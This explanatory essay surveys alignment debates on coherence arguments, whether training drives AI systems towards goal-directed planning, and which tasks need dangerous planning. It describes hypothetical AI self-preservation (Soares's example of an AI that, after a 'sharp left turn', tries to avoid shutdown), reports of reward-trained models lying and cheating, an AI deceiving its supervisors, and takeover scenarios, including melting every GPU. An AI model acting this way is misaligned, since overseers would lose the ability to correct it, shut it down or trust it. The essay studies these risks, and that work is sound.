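The rule makes her choices depend on the past. When she holds B, she may accept A if she has never had A-plus, but not if she gave up A-plus earlier. Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher who defends completeness with money-pump arguments, holds that what is rational now can't depend on options that are no longer available. Thornley answered that this is the wrong standard for predicting AI. Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, whereas the safety argument depends on a prediction of what advanced systems will do, and a system might well remember what it turned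 down if doing so protects it from losses.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had already looked at incomplete preferences in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He argued that a market of traders who each maximise utility can resist exploitation without itself maximising anything. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell revised this view, arguing that a system with incomplete preferences will tend to make contracts with itself, or commit itself in advance, in ways that complete those preferences.

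A committee of two shows why a plan that works might have to be coherent. From best to worst, one member ranks the options A-plus, A, B, and the other ranks them B, A-plus, A. Each can veto any trade. The committee holds A. It can trade A for B and then B for A-plus, but it can't trade A directly for A-plus. The first member vetoes the trade for B, so the committee keeps A, even though both members prefer A-plus. They could have done better by agreeing beforehand to make both trades. With enough such agreements, the committee would act like one person with a complete ranking.

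In his response to *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley blamed the missed gain on the committee's decision rule, which he called a "myopic veto rule". The members judge each trade separately, without looking ahead. They could instead rule out any sequence of trades that ends with something worse than another available sequence would. This excludes keeping A, because they could get A-plus, but allows stopping at B or going on to A-plus. The committee then avoids the loss and still doesn't rank A-plus against B.

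Thornley has the stronger logical argument, since one rule that avoids losses without completeness is enough to refute a claim about all possible agents. Wentworth and Lorell may still be right about what tends to happen, but that depends on how easily the parts of a system can bargain and how often missed gains arise. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* proposes training agents to have gaps in their preferences so that people can still shut them down.

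Even an agent like this looks coherent over any one series of trades. The woman who gives up A-plus for B and then refuses A behaves like someone who ranks B first. On another day, when only A and B are available, she may choose A, and then no single ranking fits her choices on both days.

### Has the theory predicted anything?

Soares's "fairly tautological" remark raises the worry that the claim is empty. If "consequentialist" just means "works", no plan could work without being consequentialist. The trading example partly answers this worry, because one can compare the trader's two exchange rates without knowing how many oranges are left in the evening. Coherence and success can therefore be checked separately. But this defence holds only if people say beforehand what the trader cares about, since anyone who redescribes the trader's wishes after each loss can make every trade look coherent.

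Ngo raised a related point on 14 September 2021, in a discussion with Yudkowsky that was partly about whether "consequentialism" is a deep idea. He asked which successful predictions expected utility theory had made. Yudkowsky cited the Apollo programme, since humans went to the Moon even though evolution had trained them to run around the savanna. Ngo replied that he meant predictions people had made with the theory before they knew the answer.

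Yudkowsky thought there would be few of those, because the theory mostly predicts things that everyone already knows. He compared it with evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans will enjoy sex. Nobody is impressed by that prediction, although without evolution creatures might just as easily have wanted to roll down hills. Expected utility theory, he said, similarly predicts that people want some things more than others, act on what they think is likely, and look for another way to make money if a regulation blocks the first.

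Yudkowsky did forecast that a large network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to give weights to aspects of outcomes and to possible futures, and to divide its resources by roughly multiplying the two weights. Ngo replied that nobody had confirmed this yet. He worried that people have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits data they already have, and he saw advance prediction as almost the only reliable protection. Yudkowsky said that natural selection and humans are the only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from. Ngo thought this made the lack of successful predictions about them more serious.

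In this exchange, Yudkowsky contrasted AI with thermodynamics. About AI he had only a few cases, already observed, and a theory that he had fitted to them afterwards, so he would go by his best guess and watch for a "miracle". He thought it a mistake to wait for better evidence before drawing conclusions. This fairly describes how people reason about most things, but it gives someone who doesn't share his intuition little reason to adopt that intuition.

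Some readers of the published log took the comparison further. If an inventor presents a heat engine that beats the theoretical limit on efficiency, a physicist will look for a hidden source of energy before giving up thermodynamics. Wentworth proposed a prediction about bacteria that works similarly. A bacterium needs energy, amino acids, membrane lipids and other resources, and it can often convert one into another and back. Running both conversions at once would be wasteful. Wentworth generalised this to whole networks of reactions. He predicted that, at any given time, one should be able to assign a value to each substance such that the cell suppresses, or at least doesn't speed up, any reaction whose ingredients are worth more in total than its products.

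That is the fruit trader's problem with chemicals in place of fruit. Wentworth also predicted that the current value of a resource an organism stores, such as fat, should be a weighted sum of its values in the environments that may follow, with the same weights for every resource. He said he had seen no experimental results either way. He expected exceptions, particularly in signalling, where cells burn energy to hold a concentration steady or to respond quickly.

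One reader objected that a theory with a ready excuse for each exception is hard to refute. Wentworth answered that the excuse is itself a prediction. Biologists who examine an anomaly should find that the bacterium gets something useful for the energy it spends, and finding nothing would count very heavily against the theory. Ngo called this kind of example very useful and hoped for more. The reply does answer the objection, but a successful prediction would confirm only that evolved organisms use energy efficiently. Wentworth also distinguished coherence from consequentialism, noting that certain force fields in physics satisfy the same mathematics. For example, the net work done by gravity on a weight carried round any closed loop is zero, although gravity isn't selecting anything for its consequences.

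### One task or every task?

To the extent that the task leaves little room for waste, the story of Robert's hospital supports the conclusion that the steps of a successful plan must not defeat one another on that task. As a small change to the story shows, it doesn't support a second conclusion that is easily confused with the first, which is that a system able to make such plans has one stable goal in all situations.

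Suppose Robert runs two hospitals with separate budgets. In one he saves as many lives as he can, and in the other he raises as much revenue as he can. Each plan is coherent, and because he can't move money between the hospitals, pursuing two goals wastes nothing. If somebody merges the budgets, Robert has to decide how much revenue a life is worth. If he uses one rate in the morning and another in the afternoon, he may end up with fewer lives saved and less revenue than he could have had. Shared resources therefore create pressure towards one set of priorities. The pressure is weak when a system does many separate jobs for different people. Priorities can also change from one year's budget to the next without waste.

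Yudkowsky's case for something closer to the second conclusion depends on his view of how minds generalise. Ngo had suggested that natural selection made humans consequentialist for one environment, and that they remain so in a new one only because they can reflect on their own thinking or because the two environments are very similar. "False," Yudkowsky replied. He thought that although the human brain is large, the coherence in it is simple, and that a simple pattern can carry over to very different circumstances. Ngo asked whether the instinct not to kill people was one of these simple patterns, and Yudkowsky said no. The Moon landings are good evidence that the ability to plan carries over, but much weaker evidence that a single goal comes with it, since the people who built the rockets wanted many different things.

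## Does training push AI systems towards such plans?

Even if plans for hard things have to be coherent, AI developers might still train systems that don't make such plans. The attractor claim concerns this possibility. An attractor is a state that many different starting points lead to, like the bottom of a bowl for a marble released anywhere on its sides. In his September 2021 summary, Soares wrote that "generic training" tends to make a system's plans "lase", just as it tends to make its beliefs true.

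In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares described good capabilities as an attractor well with "a free parameter", which is the system's target. He argued that many kinds of training teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and that a simple logical structure lies behind those lessons, much as arithmetic lies behind pooling and dividing apples. He saw no comparable well that would draw the target towards what the developers want.

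Soares uses "sharp left turn" for the change that occurs when a system slides into the well. The system's abilities begin to work in domains far from its training, while the good behaviour it learned in training breaks down. In his illustration, a fictional company trains an AI to let certain characters remove it from video games, and concludes that alignment is easy. After the turn, the AI reasons as well as ever, but it starts trying to avoid shutdown. Soares didn't mean that an AI has to rewrite itself for this to happen. Humans far surpassed chimpanzees without being able to redesign their own brains.

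He also remarked that humans "aren't all that lawful in an absolute sense". This makes the claim more alarming in one way, because a system could become dangerous long before it was fully coherent. But it also means that a system can be very capable and still quite incoherent, so human achievements are weak evidence about what a fully coherent system would be like.

### How good is the comparison with beliefs?

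Training tends to remove false beliefs that matter to the task. Suppose developers train an AI to run a household, and it believes that the shops close at eight when they close at six. The mistake disrupts the shopping, then the cooking, then the collection of a parcel. The correction is the same whatever the AI was trying to do, because the shops have only one closing time.

Suppose the AI buys flowers every Monday because its developers reward a cheerful house, and throws them out every Tuesday because they also reward tidy tables. If the developers score cheerfulness on Mondays and tidiness on Tuesdays, and ignore the cost of the flowers, both habits earn full marks and training changes neither. If they charge the AI for the flowers, buying them and then throwing them out lowers its score. Even then, no fact about the world determines whether the AI should give up cheerfulness or tidiness.

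So a false belief can be exposed by many kinds of evidence, whereas training corrects a clash between actions only where it affects the reward. The contrast is not absolute. Training also leaves a false belief alone if nothing the system does depends on it. Soares, whose example was a mental map of a maze, allowed that people might add walls for political reasons or leave out distant regions because it is dark. A shared budget, like that of Robert's merged hospitals, can also expose some clashes between actions.

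The first commenter on Soares's 2022 post accepted that accurate thinking and the coherent pursuit of goals have a logical structure, but asked why an AI should become coherent in its goals before it becomes superhuman at science, or at about the same time. Training might produce scientific skill much faster than coherent goals, even if both draw on the same structure. Matter and energy are equivalent, for example, but making even a little matter takes an enormous amount of energy. Someone who inferred before the industrial revolution that people with huge amounts of energy would soon be making huge amounts of matter would have been badly wrong. Similarly, knowing that training would eventually produce coherent goals wouldn't tell us how long that would take or what the AI would be like along the way.

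### One method or many?

Ngo asked Yudkowsky on 8 September why gradient descent should find strong general planners more often than other systems that score well. Yudkowsky replied that it depends on how hard one optimises. Hard problems contain many subproblems, and an easy way to solve them all is with patterns that overlap and work together. He thought that many search methods would find such patterns before finding a separate solution for each subproblem.

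Suppose a search takes 5 days to find a trick for one subproblem and 60 days to find a method that solves all of them. With 4 subproblems, the search finds all the tricks in 20 days and stops before it reaches the method. With 40, the tricks would take 200 days, so the search finds the method first. Gradient descent complicates this because it works by small improvements to the score. Each trick improves the score as soon as it is in place, but gradient descent would have trouble finding a general method that did nothing until it was complete. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on unfinished versions of the method being useful too.

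His example of overlap was a system trained to drive red cars that can also drive blue ones. He said developers might train a system to refuse to drive blue cars, but if they made it very good at driving red cars, it would have the basic ability to drive blue ones even if it had never been trained on them.

The example is convincing because everyone knows that paint has nothing to do with steering. With other pairs of skills, people have to guess whether the two are connected. Yudkowsky thought that people who don't know what two skills have in common will overestimate how easily an AI could have one without the other. Ngo suspected that people who don't know how human abilities work have the opposite bias and lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that this happens too. He said that someone who had never heard of the visual and auditory cortex would be more inclined to assume that any thinking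 being must both see and hear.

GPT-3 gave Yudkowsky some support. The economist Robin Hanson, who had debated him about self-improving AI, had expected AI to need training in many specific domains, with little carrying over between them. Yudkowsky had argued that humans design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex", and GPT-3 turned out to be more general than even he had expected, with a simpler architecture. This is evidence that skills carry over, but it doesn't show that a system pursues a target coherently. In a later exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3's shallow memorising was some evidence for a rival view, which he attributed to Dario Amodei and thought close to Paul Christiano's.

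Yudkowsky also gave a reason to expect AI systems to pursue goals instead of following rules. Ngo had suggested that obedience might be as natural a goal for a mind as making paperclips. Yudkowsky asked why, in that case, a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. Because the world is complicated, even a simple goal requires complicated behaviour. A rulebook would need a vast number of entries of the form "if you observe this, do that" to achieve the same results, while a mind that models the world can work out what to do from the goal. Ngo agreed that this makes consequentialist reasoning valuable, but he was asking whether a concept such as obedience could be the top-level goal, which the length of rulebooks doesn't settle.

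In a tweet quoted by a reader under Soares's post, Ronny Fernandez made a related argument. He wrote that ideal agency has a short description and many practical approximations, so a wide range of starting points should lead to general intelligence. Human values take much longer to describe, which makes them a small target within that range. He conceded that a particular workable agent may not have a short description, and that running time also matters in machine learning, since training can favor a large table of answers that takes one step to use over a short rule that takes a thousand.

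The most direct pressure towards coherence comes from penalties for wasted effort. Yudkowsky said that to the extent that training removes habits like the orange trader's, it makes small parts of the learner locally coherent, although no part checks the whole. The learner doesn't have to reason about utility functions, only to face tasks so difficult that you have to "stop stepping on your own feet" to succeed. Yudkowsky thought that many different starting points would lead to this same result. The argument applies wherever waste lowers the score, as it does when the trader is scored on how much fruit is left. It doesn't apply to the household AI's flowers unless the score counts them too.

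### From flint handaxes to nuclear power

Natural selection is the only process known to have produced creatures that can plan a Moon landing, and Yudkowsky relied on it for much of his case. In his account, early humans may have become cleverer because sexual selection favoured neatly chipped flint handaxes. At some point, outwitting other humans became an advantage, and doing so required modelling them. A brain that can model others can also model itself, and Yudkowsky thought this did a great deal to make human intelligence general. All of this selection was for reproduction on the savannah. The genes that helped people make handaxes and outwit others also gave humans the ability to build nuclear power plants, although that ability had never helped their ancestors reproduce.

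Yudkowsky made the remark about nuclear power in reply to Ngo, who had asked how much extra reward an AI that designs nanomachines would get from starting to model humans, compared with getting better at nanoengineering. Yudkowsky argued that a skill can develop alongside others without ever being rewarded itself. Ngo replied that this holds only for creatures that have to keep learning new goals every generation.

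Ngo was referring to what he called the genetic bottleneck, which is that parents can't pass their knowledge on through their genes, so every child has to work it out again. He argued that this constraint made individual humans much better at novel tasks than they would otherwise be. He also argued that it made them more "agentic", by which he roughly meant having large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods. Yudkowsky said this seemed "indisputable". He also accepted that humans evolved in environments where they had to run around surviving all day, whereas an AI might spend its training on mathematics.

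Yudkowsky estimated the size of the bottleneck in a later conversation with the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, or 2 bits, which makes 750 megabytes. Alexander and Yudkowsky assumed that 90% of this is junk and that a tenth of the rest deals with wiring the brain. That leaves about 7.5 megabytes of instructions for a brain with 100 trillion synapses. Gradient descent adjusts the connections of a large network directly, so what it finds doesn't have to fit into anything so small.

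Yudkowsky used this figure to explain why no choice of training data would give an AI a human conscience. But it also supports Ngo's position, because if a tight bottleneck is part of why humans generalise so well, the human example is a weaker guide to training without one. Yudkowsky had already conceded something like this in September 2021, when he said that a system would plausibly be slower to generalise to taking over the world if developers stuck to memorisation for recognising patterns, kept the search separate and imposed nothing like the genetic bottleneck.

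Evolution also works less directly than AI developers do. It shaped a learning process that then shapes each person over a lifetime. Alexander realised during the conversation that he had been conflating these two stages, and that in AI training a single algorithm does both jobs. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, makes a similar point about the brain-like AI he expects researchers to invent. Its programmers would write the reward function themselves, while evolution had to influence behaviour through innate drives such as hunger. Byrnes calls one step of indirection "probably better than two", though he says nobody yet knows what reward function to write.

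This difference bears mainly on the free parameter. Soares's central example was that people use condoms even though natural selection gave them the ability to understand genetic fitness. When Yudkowsky raised a similar point in 2021, Ngo answered that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so it isn't surprising that evolution failed to point them at it. Developers can at least reward a system that already has the relevant concepts. Yudkowsky replied that hard optimisation tends to produce things that correlate with what one selected for, instead of the thing itself.

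Another reader of Soares's post attributed the human leap to language and writing. Language let many brains work on the same problem, and writing gave them an external memory. If that is right, the leap may have come more from people pooling their knowledge than from a change in how any one brain plans. Soares had heard this objection before and declined to argue about it in the post.

The human example also shows how rarely evolution reached this kind of planning, since only one of millions of species smelts iron. Yudkowsky took the absence of animals with iron claws as a sign of how much specialised abilities leave out. But it also suggests that, at the pressures evolution applies, optimisation can settle on a great many outcomes other than this kind of planning. His remark that the result depends on how hard one optimises is a fair reply, so the attractor claim needs an estimate of how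 hard developers will optimise.

### Habits that training never rewards

Ngo expected an AI to lack traits that its training gave it no reason to acquire. He imagined one that learns to do scientific experiments that take a few hours or days. It might reason very well in the short term but forget what it was doing if left running for a month, because it never had to learn to keep long-term memories.

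Yudkowsky agreed that limiting an AI's attention span was a sensible precaution but didn't think such measures would make it safe. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model, was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) but could then handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by this tenfold increase but said a hundredfold one would surprise him a little. Yudkowsky said it wouldn't surprise him. If the tenfold increase carried over to projects, an AI trained on three-day experiments could keep going for a month. Ngo's limit would therefore protect people only if the training tasks stayed far shorter than the projects they were worried about.

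Ngo also thought it would be very hard for an AI to start modelling itself by accident. Nearly every organism has some kind of self-model, but he thought this was built in very deeply, and doubted that an AI would acquire one without strong pressure. Yudkowsky thought one had to ask not only whether science requires a self-model, but also whether developers would build something very close to having one, which could then easily acquire one if it was even slightly useful for the task.

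Both examples reflect Ngo's view that a system can have a little or a lot of the ability to reason about its effects on the world, depending on its training data. Yudkowsky was more interested in the machinery that any amount of this ability requires. He said that in the sixteenth century, asking for one mRNA vaccine would not have been very different from asking for a hundred million. That is true of vaccines because nearly all the difficulty is in making the first one, but planning ability seems to increase more gradually. Yudkowsky himself called the cat a "baby consequentialist", which suggests that an animal can have some of this ability without having enough to build a spaceship.

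Katja Grace argued in 2022 that economic demand and training may favour only a weak kind of goal-directedness, which need not grow into the single-minded kind people fear. Ngo found some support for this in humans, whose goals and styles of reasoning vary greatly with the culture they grow up in. He thought that if the most capable planners known are this irregular, AI systems slightly above their level could be too. Yudkowsky expected such irregularities to matter less as ability increases, and saw signs of this in people like John von Neumann, who thought about politics and utility functions as well as mathematics.

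Learning can also stop before it reaches the habit that would score best. Alexander imagined a five-year-old whose brain tries out the rules "never steal" and "don't steal if you'll get caught". The child is bad at predicting when that will happen, so he gets caught, settles on never stealing and doesn't reconsider after growing up. Yudkowsky rejected this as an account of children, because he thought evolution had given them special equipment for dealing with cheating and punishment. But he accepted that learning could get stuck this way in other cases. For example, a child might learn never to press a red button and never find out that pressing it is fine as long as he also presses a blue one. A learner that experiments more is less likely to get stuck.

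### Learning to predict and learning from reward

Pretraining and reinforcement learning put very different pressure on an AI system's plans. In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, developers train the model to predict the next piece of a text. In reinforcement learning, the system tries things, gets a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high scores.

The wedding family's first plan had them collecting the cake from the baker at home while they were on the train. A network trained to predict the family's emails scores better by reproducing this clash than by correcting it. A network that tries out plans, and is rewarded only if everyone is seated by three with the cake, does better if it avoids the clash. When the only reward comes at the end, it depends on every step, so more kinds of clash can lower the score on longer tasks. In November 2023,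 Soares linked the ability to do long tasks with "wanting", by which he meant only that a system keeps steering towards an outcome when obstacles appear.

Byrnes describes pretraining as a strange mechanism that turns observations directly into behaviour. When the next letter in a text is an "a", the network learns to produce an "a" there. He argues that people don't work like this, because they copy others only when they want to. Someone who sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream learns how to get some, but won't want to join the queue unless they want ice cream.

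To show how much of a language model's ability comes from imitation, Byrnes gives partly invented odds that it will solve a difficult proof. They start at 1 in 10⁵⁰ for a random network and rise to 0.1% after pretraining. Reinforcement learning from human or AI ratings raises them to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raises them to 30%. Measured in bits, pretraining contributes about 156 of the 164 gained, and the two kinds of reinforcement learning together contribute about 8. On these figures, reinforcement learning mostly selects among patterns the network already learned from human text.

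Even if the odds were exact, counting in bits would understate the importance of the last stage, just as it understates the value of retries. Raising the success rate from 1% to 30% adds only about 5 bits, but it often lets a system finish a project with several such steps by retrying each one several times, which it could almost never do at 1%.

Byrnes wrote in 2025 that his emphasis on imitation might stop being right if developers greatly expanded this last kind of training, which rewards success on a task by whatever means work. He cited reports from heavy users that models with more of it lie and cheat more than their predecessors. He blamed some of this on faulty training tasks that the models could pass by cheating, which developers can fix. He was more worried about brain-like AI, which would learn all its behaviour from reward. In the comments, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher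 whose views Byrnes had summarised, said he expected any such shift to be gradual, with developers probably using language models as components of systems like MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing AI, which plans ahead using a learned model.

Byrnes calls a stronger version of the attractor claim the "Training Argument". The argument is that training selects for high reward, and the highest reward goes to a system that explicitly pursues only reward, so better training methods should bring systems closer to pure consequentialism, which means caring only about the state of the world after one has acted, not about what happens on the way. Byrnes thinks this points to "something real and scary" for brain-like AI with the reward functions people normally use. But he believes human brains build compassion and respect for norms with a different kind of reward function, which researchers might learn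 to copy.

Byrnes wrote that Yudkowsky expected AIs to be pure consequentialists, and a commenter objected that Yudkowsky had never claimed that AIs would care only about the distant future. Byrnes then added a note to his essay acknowledging that he might have misread Yudkowsky. Either way, the attractor claim doesn't require pure consequentialism. For example, a family that refuses to speed, even when it is late, can still have a very good plan for getting to a wedding.

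Jeremy Gillen once believed that the danger from an AI depended on how much reinforcement learning went into it. He rejects this belief in a post that begins *After finishing MATS 2, I believed this* (MATS is a training programme for AI safety researchers). He accepts that people typically design reinforcement learning to encourage goal-directedness, but argues that the connection disappears once we know that a system is highly capable, because such a system must already be somewhat goal-directed, however it learned. Similarly, belonging to a running club is good evidence that someone can run a long way, but it adds little if we already know that they have finished a marathon.

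Gillen's argument assumes that high capability requires goal-directedness, so it can't be evidence for that assumption. It also establishes only that highly capable systems must have some goal-directedness, and the amount could still depend on their training. Researchers could test this by comparing two systems that do equally well on the same long projects, one trained mainly on human examples and the other mainly with reward. They would put an unfamiliar obstacle in front of each and see how persistently it tried to get round it. If the reward-trained system were consistently more persistent, developers would have some choice about how laser-like their AI becomes, even when it is highly capable.

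## Which useful tasks require such planning?

If people can get what they need from weaker planners, it matters less how laser-like a highly capable AI would be. Soares guessed that this is where Ngo stops agreeing with the argument. In the log of Ngo and Yudkowsky's discussion, he imagines Ngo citing AlphaGo, GPT and AlphaFold as evidence that people can save the world without laser-like planners. Soares suspected that Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about how much shallow systems can do, and much less about which acts would end the danger. But Ngo had said that they probably disagreed about geopolitics too, which affects how much an AI would have to do.

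### Why Yudkowsky asks for a pivotal act

Yudkowsky judges a proposed task by whether it would stop someone else from destroying the world. He expected careful groups to have a lead of at most two years. If they use that time for harmless work, the reckless groups catch up. He told Ngo that if a rock could save the world, he could build a very safe rock. In 2022 he made the same point about a sponge, which is perfectly safe but does nothing about a rival laboratory that catches up six months later.

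His usual example of a powerful enough act is building tiny self-replicating machines that melt every graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that developers use to train AI. He used the example to show roughly how much power the task requires. He didn't recommend it, because the complications of working in the open air would make the project needlessly hard to align, and he said he had something easier in mind. The example also let him avoid defending his real candidate, which he thought was just as far outside acceptable politics.

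Soares thinks such an act needs a long and clever plan because people could otherwise just get started. Yudkowsky made a similar argument when Ngo suggested an AI that outputs only a short, high-level plan. He wrote a one-line program that prints a message telling Ngo to go and save the world. The program is completely safe, but its plan is useless. Yudkowsky thinks the danger depends on how hard the AI has to work to find a plan, even if the plan is short. He argues that people would already be carrying out a workable plan if it were easy to think of. To find one that is hard to think of, an AI must understand many complicated things and work out where they would lead.

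Ngo complained that talking about pivotal acts "builds in doom by default". His complaint is understandable, since an optimist has to name an act that would work, while a pessimist only has to find fault with each suggestion. Ngo accepted the framing for the sake of the discussion, but said his own ideas about such acts weren't very specific. Yudkowsky insisted on the framing because he thought many people were hopeful only because they assumed less dangerous uses of AI could save the world.

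### From proofs to persuasion

Yudkowsky worried least about mathematics. He imagined aliens who would give us a safe superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. In that case, he said, one plausible way to save the world would be to build a shallow system that memorised a huge number of patterns by practising on proofs and then searched very widely. Mathematicians pursue goals, because they prove smaller results on the way to bigger ones, so some part of the system would have to direct the search. But he thought that part might not need to be able to think about itself.

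Ngo had in mind a system that understands mathematics more deeply than humans do and perhaps understands nothing else. Yudkowsky thought that a system at the level of a village idiot, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. In a comment on the views Ngo wrote up later that month, Yudkowsky said he was "pretty fine" with the idea of an AI proving the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics, before the world ended. He objected that a proof doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

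He gave several reasons why science is more dangerous than mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof, but humans have to understand and judge a scientific result. An AI scientist also has to model the real world, because its hypotheses are about that world. And scientists usually have to design experiments. For example, to find out whether a houseplant is wilting from thirst or rot, a scientist could take several cuttings and water only half of them. The scientist chooses this experiment because its result will depend on the answer, and choosing actions for their results is consequentialism in Yudkowsky's sense.

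An AI that only analysed data other people had collected would not need to think up experiments. Yudkowsky agreed that studying the output of a particle collider that the AI had neither built nor run would be "a structural step down" from ordinary science. He thought it might be less dangerous than active science and more dangerous than mathematics, although training could still produce an active scientist as a simple way of doing the job. Ngo thought there was a continuous range here. He argued that a scientist needs far less influence on the world than the head of a company, and that equations in physics are barely separable from mathematics. Yudkowsky again replied that he could think of no pivotal act that used only the ability to analyse existing data.

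Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to a question that could settle part of their disagreement when they discussed protein folding. In 2008, some people doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold. By 2021, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had largely done it without general intelligence. Ngo asked why designing nanotechnology, such as a microscopic system that assembles itself into a computer, would be so different. Yudkowsky agreed that the answer could matter a great deal. If the challenges were of the same kind, he said, people could perhaps design nanotechnology with AlphaFold 3, which would be just as safe as AlphaFold 2.

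He didn't believe they were, but didn't explain the difference in detail in that exchange. He allowed that an AI might design nanosystems the way a beaver builds dams, with specialised abilities and no general understanding. He counted this among the more plausible lucky breaks, but did not expect it by default. In 2022 he gave a more specific reason. Developers can't let an AI fail at building nanotechnology a million times in training, so it would have to learn on tasks that are easier to repeat and then apply that skill to something very different. This makes it more likely that the AI would have to think in a general way.

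A reader of the published log suggested giving the AI little more than physics and chemistry and testing its designs in simulations and sealed environments. The reader thought such an AI wouldn't need to be an agent. The suggestion is most convincing for designing a part that people can test separately, and less so for machines that have to find every GPU in the world, because somebody or something has to foresee what those machines will meet outside the laboratory.

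Ngo's own candidate was alignment research. He argued that natural selection had shaped human brains a great deal for seeking power and very little for science. Developers can train AI the other way round, so he thought an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but again warned against overestimating the gap.

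He also considered alignment research a particularly bad task to give an AI, because it would require the AI to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He thought both were more dangerous than designing nanosystems. He said that an AI people could trust to build a friendly AI would already have to be fully aligned. This objection is strongest against giving an AI the whole problem. An assistant that tests one proposed method or looks for mistakes in a proof doesn't obviously need to know much about psychology.

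Ngo also listed two largely political tasks. One was to monitor AI projects well enough for the United States and China to work on a joint project without each suspecting the other of racing in secret. The other was to find arguments, demonstrations or proofs that would frighten the world's most important decision-makers into slowing AI down. Yudkowsky considered effective monitoring politically impossible and said the AI would contribute little to it. He equated sufficiently compelling arguments with superhuman manipulation, which he called just about the worst domain for trying to align an AI.

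Persuading a politician doesn't always require manipulation. Suppose an AI helps researchers build an experiment in which another AI deceives its supervisors, and any competent laboratory can repeat the experiment. A minister may find the result alarming because it is true and other scientists have confirmed it. The AI that helped the researchers would still have done some science, with the risks that Yudkowsky sees in such work.

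Yudkowsky thought there was a reason why building nanotechnology could be pivotal and proving the Riemann Hypothesis could not. Preventing everyone else from building an AI means acting on a complicated world against people who don't want to be stopped, so a planner has to anticipate what they will do. This is a good reason to expect any single act of this kind to be dangerous, but it applies less to work that affects the world through many other people's decisions.

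### More hands or deeper plans?

People often know how to do a task but have too few workers to finish it, whereas Soares's argument assumes that they fail because they don't know what to do. Suppose a port needs a salt-resistant paint, and chemists have a list of 6,000 candidates that each take one technician a day to test. A team of 10 would need 600 working days, but 1,000 copies of an AI, each running a robot, could finish in 6 days. The copies would follow the same simple plan as the team and need no more foresight.

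Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks AI could gain much of its power in ways like this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that AI systems may understand roughly the same things as humans, or understand them less well, and make up for it with advantages such as much greater speed. He calls Yudkowsky "wildly overconfident" in predicting that they will be very alien and understand much that humans don't.

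He also expects early AI systems to do impressive engineering by combining many smaller skills. Developers would train them on short tasks with quick feedback, then use them in large collaborative projects, at first alongside many humans. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, had similarly proposed in 2019 that a collection of specialised services could provide the benefits of general AI. Science already works largely this way. Chemists choose each experiment based on the results of the last, and most see only a small part of the drug or battery they are helping to develop.

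Ngo had a related reason for hope. He attributed most of the risk of catastrophe to AI trained by open-ended reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to pursue goals in a rich environment over a long time. He thought such AI was a long way off, because feedback from the real world is slow and rich artificial environments are hard to build. He expected AI trained on limited tasks to have changed the situation by then. Yudkowsky granted that the limits on the tasks offered some protection, but he didn't think a shortage of environments would hold developers back for long, because setting a hard problem is usually easier than solving one.

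A project that combines services still needs coherence. If one team designs a battery for a light car and another designs a heavy frame, the car may not work, however good each team is. Somebody has to make the parts fit, and Soares counts the whole arrangement of humans and AI systems as a plan. So Drexler and Christiano haven't shown that hard projects can succeed with clumsy plans. Their proposal spreads the plan over an organisation, so that no single AI needs to hold all of it and people can inspect what passes between the parts.

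People can also make up for what an AI lacks. Ngo pointed out that some things, such as a spinning wheel, are trivial for engineers but very hard for evolution. Animals might have ended up very different if they had evolved with a little help from humans. He thought AI systems that are far from general might similarly achieve much more with human help.

But a small improvement in reliability can remove the need for that help. In comments on Ngo's write-up, the researcher Carl Shulman noted that fewer errors at each step of a long chain of reasoning could have a disproportionate effect in fields such as programming, engineering and strategy. The 20-step project described earlier, for example, went from usually failing to nearly always succeeding once each step became slightly more reliable. This supports Christiano's view, since an AI can become able to do long projects without learning a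 new way of thinking. It also supports Yudkowsky's, because an AI that needs constant help may be only a small improvement away from needing hardly any.

### Must one act be decisive?

Christiano argues that no single act has to save the world, because aligned AI systems could reduce the danger in several ways at once. They could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and use up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, if AI-assisted engineers have already repaired most of the world's insecure software, a hostile AI will find fewer computers to take over.

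Christiano also thinks the search for pivotal acts leads to bad politics. A laboratory powerful enough to stop everybody else from building AI could also impose whatever world order it liked, and governments would correctly see this as a threat to their existence. He thinks restrictions on powerful computers are unlikely by historical standards, but that ordinary politics is still much more likely to produce them than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of humanity's chances would suggest.

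*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* takes a position between them. It replaces "pivotal act" with "AI defense system", a term that leaves the form of the defence open and avoids some needless arguments about melting GPUs. The requirement is still demanding, because the defence needs an aligned AI capable enough to protect people from unaligned ones.

In 2022, Yudkowsky replied that no weak pivotal act exists. Such an act would have to be within reach of an AI too weak to be dangerous, prevent anyone else from destroying the world a year later, and be something people couldn't already do without AI. He gave the example of having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter to improve public debate. He thought this would be nice, but that some other laboratory would build dangerous AI anyway. He also noted that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at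 an act like destroying all GPUs, because people would notice.

Chemists searching for a paint can fail a thousand times and lose only money, and they learn something from each failure, but a failed attempt to disarm one's rivals puts them on guard. So Yudkowsky has a good reason to think that a sudden, decisive act against opposition needs unusually good planning. That reason doesn't apply to Christiano's smaller contributions, many of which people can try, correct and try again. To argue against those, Yudkowsky needs his other claim, that they will come too late or achieve too little.

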